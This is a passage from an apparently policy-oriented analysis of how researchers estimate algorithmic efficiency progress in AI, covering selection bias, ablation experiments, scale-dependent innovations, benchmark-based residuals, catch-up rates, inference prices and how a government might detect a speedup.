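Methods get 20% of the credit in one order and 40% in the other, so their Shapley value is the average, 30%. If data is a separate factor, there are six orders to average. In this example, the order would not matter on a logarithmic scale, because more compute always halves the errors and better methods always cut them by a quarter. That is why the earlier calculations of shares in effective compute needed no averaging.

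Usually nobody has trained the intermediate models, such as the old design with the new amount of compute. Analysts use their fitted equation to predict how those models would have performed, so any error in the equation also affects the shares. Averaging treats the two factors evenly, but it adds no evidence about how the missing models would have performed.

For image recognition, Epoch AI's summary of the 2022 study attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data. The shares varied widely with the models compared. The share attributed to algorithms was 71% for the improvement from AlexNet to a later design, ResNeXt-101, but only 25% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to a larger model, BiT-L.

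For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the gains to more compute and data, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share tended to be smaller in comparisons between more recent models. It was 44% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, and 13% between a 2018 transformer and Gopher, a much larger model from 2021. Ho and colleagues think the share probably fell because spending on compute rose faster than methods improved, rather than because researchers were finding fewer improvements, since their estimated rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after 2018.

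### The selection-bias objection

Ho and colleagues use an equation that assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could seriously distort the results. Developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train, so the quality of their methods may influence how much compute and data they use.

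If developers with better methods also train larger models, analysts will credit scale with some of the benefit of those methods and underestimate algorithmic progress. If those developers train smaller models, analysts will underestimate the effect of scale and overestimate algorithmic progress.

Companies with better training methods could plausibly have either larger or smaller datasets. A company with the skills to build a very large dataset probably has good training methods too. But a company with much better methods than its rivals might be able to release the leading model without a very large dataset, and so have less reason to build one. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

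To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' records, but with invented losses, so that he knew the true rate of progress. He set that rate at 45% a year and ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods. The standard analysis gave 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much he assumed methods to vary between developers, and he warns against taking the exact sizes seriously.

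Whitfill also offers tentative evidence that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37. Whitfill puts the value from Ho and colleagues at about 0.04, while the NeurIPS version gives 0.030. Since the estimated rate of progress is a yearly gain divided by this exponent, he suggests that it could be about nine times too high, in which case a halving time of eight months would become six years.

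Selection bias probably can't explain the whole difference. In Whitfill's simplified equation, the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss is the growth of data multiplied by β, plus the gain from better methods. Selection bias changes how much of the fall is attributed to each, but not the total. With Ho and colleagues' values and data growing by, say, 50% a year, the total is about 0.05. If β were 0.37, extra data alone would account for a fall of 0.15, so methods must have become worse each year. This is only a rough check, because Ho and colleagues fitted a fuller equation, but it supports Whitfill's caution that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

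Ho and colleagues had already offered one such reason. About 80% of the models in their records with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, scaling laws with very different exponents predict similar improvements, so it is hard to tell from the data which exponent is right. That weakens the case for a ninefold error, but it also means the records don't determine β well, and the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on β.

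Ho has since accepted that developers differ in the quality of their methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different approaches all suggest such rates are possible. But Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from historical records, so the agreement between these approaches is weaker evidence than it may seem.

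Ho also gives an example that depends less on the overall trend. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same amount of compute to train. Ho estimates an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year from this comparison. The improvement at equal compute is good evidence that software got better, but to express it as a compute saving, he has to rely on how scores rose with compute across other GPT models. If the larger of those models also used better methods, he overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the saving.

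Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid selection bias. Researchers can run experiments in which they assign compute or methods themselves, or look for events that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify if it shrank a developer's final training run without slowing its research.

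## Estimates from controlled training experiments

The most common experiment of the kind Whitfill suggests is an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without one innovation and compare the compute each version needs to reach the same score. The ratio of the two amounts is the innovation's efficiency gain.

Gundlach and colleagues used controlled training experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, was first released in November 2025 and has since been revised.

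### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues replaced modern parts of a tiny transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older ones. For each version, they tried several learning rates, which control how much the network changes at each training step. They measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these models predicted text poorly.

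| Innovation | What it changes | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | When the network rescales its internal numbers | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | A function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | The formula for rescaling | 1.09x |
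| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the learning rate changes during training | under 1.05x |

Multiplying separate gains like these overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, they expected a difference of 3.55x but found only 1.33x. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave 7.9x instead of the predicted 21.7x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The combined gains also depend on the measurement method, since the 1.33x and 7.9x figures come from curves fitted to many models, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x and 5.9x, respectively.

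Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took rough estimates from other studies. These were 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together with the measured 7.9x, these give a total of about 76x, and the historical estimate is 290 times larger than that.

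### Two curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text, and fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α.

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

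With these exponents, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve the part of the loss above 1.9, while an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 18-fold with each halving. The table applies the exponents to the measured gap of 7.9x at the first level of loss, where the transformer's compute is set to 1.

| Loss above 1.9 | Transformer compute | LSTM compute | Efficiency gain |
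|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9x |
| 2.5 | 27 | 780 | 29x |
| 1.7 | 1,700 | 250,000 | about 140x |

The experiments cover the first two rows, for which an earlier version of the paper gave 6.3x and 26x. The last row is an extrapolation.

The transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093 with the post-2017 changes and 0.089 without them. Gundlach and colleagues consider these close enough to treat the combined gain from the changes as constant across compute scales, but over a millionfold increase in compute, the difference would nearly double that gain.

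Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent innovation, the switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data, which became known as Kaplan scaling. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Using that study's scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the switch gives a gain of about 1.8x at 10^21 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, and 18x at 10^24. These figures hold only if developers followed the Kaplan advice before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

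They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they treat as typical for a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed the total gain as follows.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

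The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The total gain is about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in the historical estimate. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. If a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes only the amount of compute, the model's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows about 63% a year at the historical pace of compute growth. Its gain over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all, using the paper's constant 2x for mixture-of-experts. Both rates are correct, but only the second shows that the developer has made no further algorithmic improvements.

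### How far the extrapolation holds

The reconstruction depends on extrapolating the curves, which Ho calls heroic because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the conclusions concern models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute. To test how much the exponents matter, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between them 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485x to 35,860x, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case.

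Some evidence suggests that the curves hold for part of that distance. At 2017 compute levels, they give the transformer about a 77x advantage over the LSTM. Ho and colleagues attributed 60x to the same change, and a separate estimate from translation results published in 2017 gives 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP. The extrapolation is therefore roughly right, or somewhat high, at about 100 times the compute of the LSTM experiments. No comparable test exists at 10^22 FLOP because nobody has trained a competitive LSTM at that scale.

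The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rates of both models, removed a standard setting that hurt the LSTM, and checked that one layer worked better than two. But they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that narrow the gap.

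Newer evidence on mixture-of-experts models suggests that their 88% figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of these models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20x at 10^20. The estimates differ, but neither study supports treating the gain as a constant 2x.

I would not read much into how closely the reconstructed total matches the historical one. Whitfill's selection-bias argument casts doubt on the 22,000 figure, and a range from 485 to 35,860 would fit many possible histories. I am more confident that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested.

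### Sorting innovations by their need for compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, divides innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or hurt performance, until developers use a lot of compute. The researchers first classified innovations from published evidence, then tested some of them in language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly the versions reached a given loss.

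Several of these innovations change attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the stored results, and sparse attention skips many of the comparisons. FlashAttention does the same calculation as standard attention but moves less data around the chip.

| Innovation | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
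|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The results only partly support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. The compute-dependent methods helped more in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but the gains from the supposedly independent methods shrank. If the combined gain kept falling at that rate, it would soon disappear, but two model sizes are too few to tell whether it would. Training also ended well before either model had finished improving.

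The results for multi-query and sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, so their gains should be at least 1x by the paper's definition, but the reported values are below 1x. If the losses are correct, both methods had already begun to help.

The largest gains in the paper come from other researchers' results. Sanderson and colleagues credit the transformer with a gain of 20x to 50x and mixture-of-experts with 7x to 11x. The 11x figure compares the GPU time used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, so it also includes every other difference between the two models and between the chips. They conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, but their experiments cannot measure the size of the slowdown.

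Researchers also disagree about whether finding the best methods requires large amounts of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that it does, because some methods look useless in small tests. Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale.

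### What counts as an algorithm

Neither study tested changes to the training data. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combining a training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12x gain, while updating the recipe gave 3.7x.

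The two changes together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Here too, multiplying the separate gains (12x and 3.7x) overstates the total, giving about 44x.

Patel and Han offer two reasons why the balance might change in frontier models. First, small models have little capacity for low-quality text, so filtering helps them more than it helps large ones. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until using all the data works best. Second, many changes to model design are valuable because they let developers train larger models without failures, a benefit that small experiments will not show. The choice of benchmark also affects the results. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary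 English.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text, and better training data improves that score much less than it improves answers to benchmark questions. Researchers can therefore attribute most progress to the transformer when they measure prediction, but to data when they measure benchmark performance. The periods studied also differ, since Patel and Han's begins in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM.

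*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author says he is not an expert, proposes a narrower definition that separates improvements to the core learning process, such as network design and the optimiser, from better data, longer inputs, hardware-specific engineering and post-training. By this definition, and excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, the author guesses that methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

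Gains from hardware-specific engineering are easy to count twice. In the post's example, a developer buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The developer may report a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already counted that gain as compute. FlashAttention raises the same problem. In the Chicago experiments, it barely reduced the number of operations but cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

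Post-training is harder to classify. Modern reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and receive rewards for correct answers. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, regards this as partly a data breakthrough, because the method works only once earlier training has made a model good enough to succeed sometimes. But the practice problems would also be of little use without the method, so there may be no useful way to divide the gain between data and algorithms.

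Forethought thinks gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale, since small models seem to stop improving early, but it found no conclusive evidence. Current systems rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments measured the gains from it.

### What a monitor would record

If gains depend on scale, a government could mistake the effect of more hardware for better algorithms. On the fitted curves, if a developer increased its compute growth from 5x to 15x a year without changing its methods, its measured gain over the LSTM would rise from about 1.9x to 2.9x a year. A monitor who used an LSTM as the reference might then report that algorithmic progress had sped up.

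A monitor could also underestimate a new method's gain by testing it only in a small model. It might find no gain (1x), or even a loss, although the same method could save a great deal of compute in a frontier run. An efficiency figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states which older method it used for comparison and how much compute it used in the test.

Scale dependence also affects how quickly a fixed cap on training compute becomes too loose. Some proposals for caps assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 3x a year, but Forethought points out that much of this decline may have depended on larger training runs. If so, a cap would also hold back some algorithmic gains and remain effective for longer. Better data could still weaken the cap, since Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data with compute fixed at 10^19 FLOP.

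## Estimating algorithmic progress at companies that publish neither compute nor methods

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on methods they can't rebuild, and the leading developers of closed models keep their methods secret. Outsiders can still test the finished models. They place the models on one capability scale, estimate how much of each improvement extra compute alone would have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

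### From benchmark scores to a residual

The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues builds its capability scale from benchmark scores alone. It does not use release dates or training compute, so the scale does not assume in advance how either affects capability. The paper fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. It excludes models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models do little to link one test to another.

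On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 a year. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals roughly 25 ECI points.

The next step relates capability to training compute:

C = k ln F + b.

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The return to compute, k, is how much capability rises when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Algorithmic quality, b, is the capability that compute does not explain, including the effect of better data.

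Ho and colleagues found k using families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Since only compute differs within a family, the slope of capability against ln F gives k. They then calculated b for every model by subtracting k ln F from its capability, and measured how fast b rose from year to year. An increase of Δb in b raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k).

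For example, suppose a company's new model scores 0.55 above last year's and took five times as much compute. With k at 0.168, the paper's average, the extra compute explains 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. The other 0.28 is the rise in b. Since e^(0.28/0.168) is about 5.3, the company's methods have become 5.3 times as efficient. In the real data, b rose by 0.297 a year among models that set capability records, which gives the central estimate of 6x a year.

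### How much capability compute buys

Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The table shows the yearly efficiency gain that each family's value of k implies, with a 95% interval. The last row shows the full range of estimates.

| Family used to find k | k | Gain among the most capable models | Gain among the most efficient models |
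|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 8x (6x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 4x (3x to 6x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 30x (20x to 40x) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 6x (1x to 50x) | 9x (3x to 40x) |

The most efficient models are those with the highest b at the time, including small models that performed well for the little compute they used but were not the most capable overall. Their efficiency rose faster than that of the most capable models, probably because developers sometimes set capability records by spending more rather than by using the best available methods.

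Small differences in k greatly change the estimated efficiency gain. In the example above, the same two models and the same compute would give a gain of about 3x with a k of 0.20 and about 20x with a k of 0.12. When k is lower, compute explains less of the improvement, and the exponential magnifies the rest. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. None of the twelve models is a reasoning model, so k could also differ for today's leading systems.

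Analysts could instead estimate k from every model with known compute, but this would attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute. When Ho and colleagues tried this, k rose to 0.22 and the efficiency gain among the most capable models fell to 2.7x a year. Fitting compute and release date in one regression gave 20x a year, although their effects are hard to separate.

All these versions assume that better methods raise b but don't change k. A scale-dependent innovation would raise k as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. If compute stopped growing, capability would soon stop rising, however much the algorithms improved.

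The rate also varies by skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, the compute used for a model's initial training. It fits the relationship to earlier models and tests it on later ones. The relationship held up well on four of six benchmarks, but the best scores in mathematics kept rising at the same compute. These results are hard to reconcile with a sixfold efficiency gain every year across all skills, and they suggest that a capability index can average rapid progress on some tasks with very little on others.

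### Catching up with an inefficient leader

Analysts can avoid estimating k by choosing a score and tracking the least compute that any model needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16x a year at the median threshold and about 60x a year in a weighted average of the thresholds. His overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

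A direct comparison of two Alibaba models gives a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That works out to about 40x a year.

However, the estimated rate varies by threshold, from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest rate comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but nobody thinks algorithms improved that much in a week. Ho and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

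One critic argued that Scher's result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong. The two models therefore do not explain the fast rate, although using extra compute to make up for inefficient methods could still distort estimates of this kind.

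Suppose the best methods available this year could reach a certain score with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first developer to reach it uses 10^26. A year later, methods have become four times as efficient, and another developer reaches the score with 5 × 10^24. The catch-up measure shows a 20-fold fall in compute, although methods improved only fourfold. The remaining factor of five comes from the first developer's inefficiency.

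Because the method keeps only the lowest compute figures, a model can also set a false record if its compute estimate is too low. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200x until he corrected a few such estimates. Ho and colleagues used much the same method to check their own results and got a median of 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 400x. They consider this check less reliable than their main method. Scher's analysis had more models than the twelve that determine k, but some thresholds still depend on only two or three records.

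### Differences between developers

The residual combines improvements that spread through the industry with techniques that one company keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, with separate terms for the release period and the developer. They attributed the remaining variation in scores to the individual model.

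They converted the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to a model's log-odds, and being released in the last of three periods rather than the first added 0.69. Shared progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. Spread over the time between the midpoints of the first and last periods, that is about 3.5x a year.

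A yearly average may be misleading, because release in the middle period already added 0.70. By this measure, all the shared progress came before mid-2024, although the standard errors (0.18 and 0.13) are large enough that some may have come later.

The differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft used its compute 61 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The regression gives each developer its own term, which partly addresses Whitfill's objection that earlier estimates treated all companies' methods as equally good. But each term stays fixed over time, so the regression's estimates can still be misleading if one company improves faster than the others.

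Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but it mattered much more at the frontier. In the breakdown by Mertens and colleagues, compute accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

These percentages describe each model's score, so they are not shares of the improvement between the two models. That improvement was 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3. The remainder for the individual models was −1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its developer, compute and date than Llama 2 70B had done. (The parts do not quite add up because of rounding.)

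### The price of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured efficiency without estimating training compute. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

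Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits or buy better chips. To reduce the effect of profits, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so competition should keep prices close to costs. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6x a year. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2x, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. A set of competition mathematics problems gave 3.3x. The choice of hardware rate makes little difference, since the rates of 1.3x and 1.49x used earlier would give 3.5x and 3.1x.

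The selection of models matters more. When the researchers included every open-weight model instead of only those with the best scores for their price, the GPQA figure after the hardware correction fell to 0.85x, which would mean that costs rose slightly. They argue, plausibly, that developers of the other models were often aiming for something else, such as speed or other skills. But this means that the 3x rate applies to the models with the best scores for their price and is weak evidence about the average model. Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. Before any corrections, they fell 31x a year in the highest group of GPQA scores and 1.7x in the lowest.

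The same fall in the compute needed to run a model can correspond to very different changes in training efficiency. If developers always balance model size and training data in the same way, the compute needed to run a model grows roughly as the square root of the compute needed to train it, so a 3.2x fall in the first would go with a tenfold fall in the second. But a developer can also get the same score by training a smaller model on much more text. That model takes less compute to run but as much or more to train.

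### Why the rates differ

The main estimates answer different questions, so they can differ without any of them being wrong.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Efficiency of the most capable models | 6x a year (1x to 50x) |
| Scher | Fall in the compute needed for a score that someone has already reached | 16x to 60x a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed score, after hardware gains | about 3x a year |
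| Mertens and colleagues | Efficiency gains shared by all developers | 7.5x in total, or about 3.5x a year |

Mertens and colleagues find a large role for compute, which is also compatible with fast algorithmic progress. By their figures, training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while shared algorithmic progress was worth 7.5x. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 81% of those two factors combined. If compute had grown only tenfold, the same algorithmic progress would have accounted for almost half.

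Followers have advantages that the leading company lacks: they know that a result is possible, can learn from the leader's published work, and may train on its outputs. A catch-up rate of 20x is therefore no evidence that the best models would improve as if they had 20 times more compute each year. The catch-up rate is more useful to a government worried about how soon others will be able to copy a dangerous capability. To detect software-led acceleration, the government should look at the efficiency of the most capable models.

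Different definitions explain only part of the spread, because Ho and colleagues' range for a single quantity runs from 1x to 50x. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. He focuses mainly on running costs, which determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. He combines the price-based estimate with three estimates from training and gets 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. The narrower range is useful for his purpose, but the combined estimate averages training and running efficiency, which can change at different speeds.

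### When the compute estimate is wrong

For closed models, F is itself an estimate. Rearranging the capability equation shows how an error in its growth affects the result:

algorithmic factor = e^(ΔC/k) / growth in compute.

In the earlier example, a rise of 0.55 in capability was equivalent to 26 times more compute under the old methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a fivefold yearly growth rate in compute for the largest models. Analysts who assumed that rate would divide 26 by 5 and attribute a 5.3x gain to algorithms. If they had overestimated compute growth threefold, and it was really only 1.67x, the correct algorithmic factor would be 16x. Compute's share of the logarithmic gain would be 16% instead of 49%, so the analysts would have attributed to hardware much of an improvement that came mostly from software.

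A threefold error in a compute estimate is quite possible, since even Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates allow for one. Measuring over a longer period reduces the error's effect on the yearly rate. If only the last model in a three-year series has a threefold error, the yearly rate is off by a factor of about 1.4. But a government looking for a recent change cannot wait three years for the effect to shrink.

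The public evidence on GPT-6 Astra fits both a mainly algorithmic gain and a mainly hardware one. Its ECI score was 166, against 150 for GPT-5 about 13 months earlier. With the average k, ten times more compute adds about 10 points, so a 16-point rise is equivalent to about 40 times more compute. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. The hardware figures for Astra gave a range from 3.9 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At the low end of that range, compute grew fourfold and algorithms improved tenfold, while at the high end, compute grew 16-fold and algorithms improved 2.5-fold. This calculation is rough and leaves out the uncertainty in k.

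Mertens and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-4.5, for which they used an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes its own estimates for closed models. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute's contribution to the improvement would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, and the remainder for the individual models would shrink from −1.3 to −0.6. GPT-4.5 may therefore look inefficient partly because the estimate of its compute is too high. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the site's estimates, compute remained the largest source of improvement at the frontier.

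### Compute outside the initial training run

Even an accurate figure for pre-training compute leaves out other compute that improves a model. When this uncounted compute grows faster than the compute analysts count, they overestimate algorithmic progress.

If a developer starts spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, analysts who count only pre-training will overestimate the algorithmic factor twofold. Epoch AI's review puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on GPQA and a set of mathematics problems, but it found too little public data to estimate how fast post-training improves. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year without explaining it. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute those models use when answering. When they added ten such models, compute explained less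 of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, has a similar effect. The compute used to generate it is not counted in the new model's training compute. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of the efficiency gains synthetic data can bring. Some of Microsoft's 61-fold advantage may therefore come from compute used by other models rather than from better training methods.

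Distillation hides compute in the same way, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate. Including them lowered the result only from 6x to 5x a year. Some distilled models may remain in the main estimate. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

There is a good argument for keeping distilled models in estimates of catch-up progress, since followers can learn from models that already exist. The argument does not carry over to frontier progress. Distillation lets developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but as Epoch AI points out, it does not let them reach a higher capability than before with the same compute budget.

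The residual also includes gains from longer reasoning at inference. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned at length before answering and 41 when it did not. Ho and colleagues used each model's best result across different test settings, so their index compares recent models that reason at length with older ones that answered almost at once.

Price data give some idea of how much inference spending contributes to benchmark progress. The cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by 3x to 18x a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the models with the best scores for their price, holding the cost of running the test constant made progress about half as fast on GPQA Diamond and about 15% slower on competition mathematics. They recommend that evaluators publish the cost of each result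 along with the score. Analysts could then compare models at equal inference spending, even if developers kept their training compute secret.

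## How soon a speedup could be detected in public data

Most estimates so far are averages over several years, but a government worried about software-led acceleration needs to know whether the rate of progress has changed recently. Without a developer's help, it can see only the scores of released models. Few models set records each year, and every score contains some error, so even a large speedup takes months to distinguish from a lucky run of releases.

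### One line or two

To test for a change of trend, analysts usually keep only the models that scored higher than every earlier release. They fit a straight line to those scores over time, and then a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − d).

Here t is a model's release date and d is the break date, when the line bends. The score rises by b points per year before the break and by b + c points per year after it, so c is the change in the rate. Analysts try many break dates, fit the bent line for each, and keep the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

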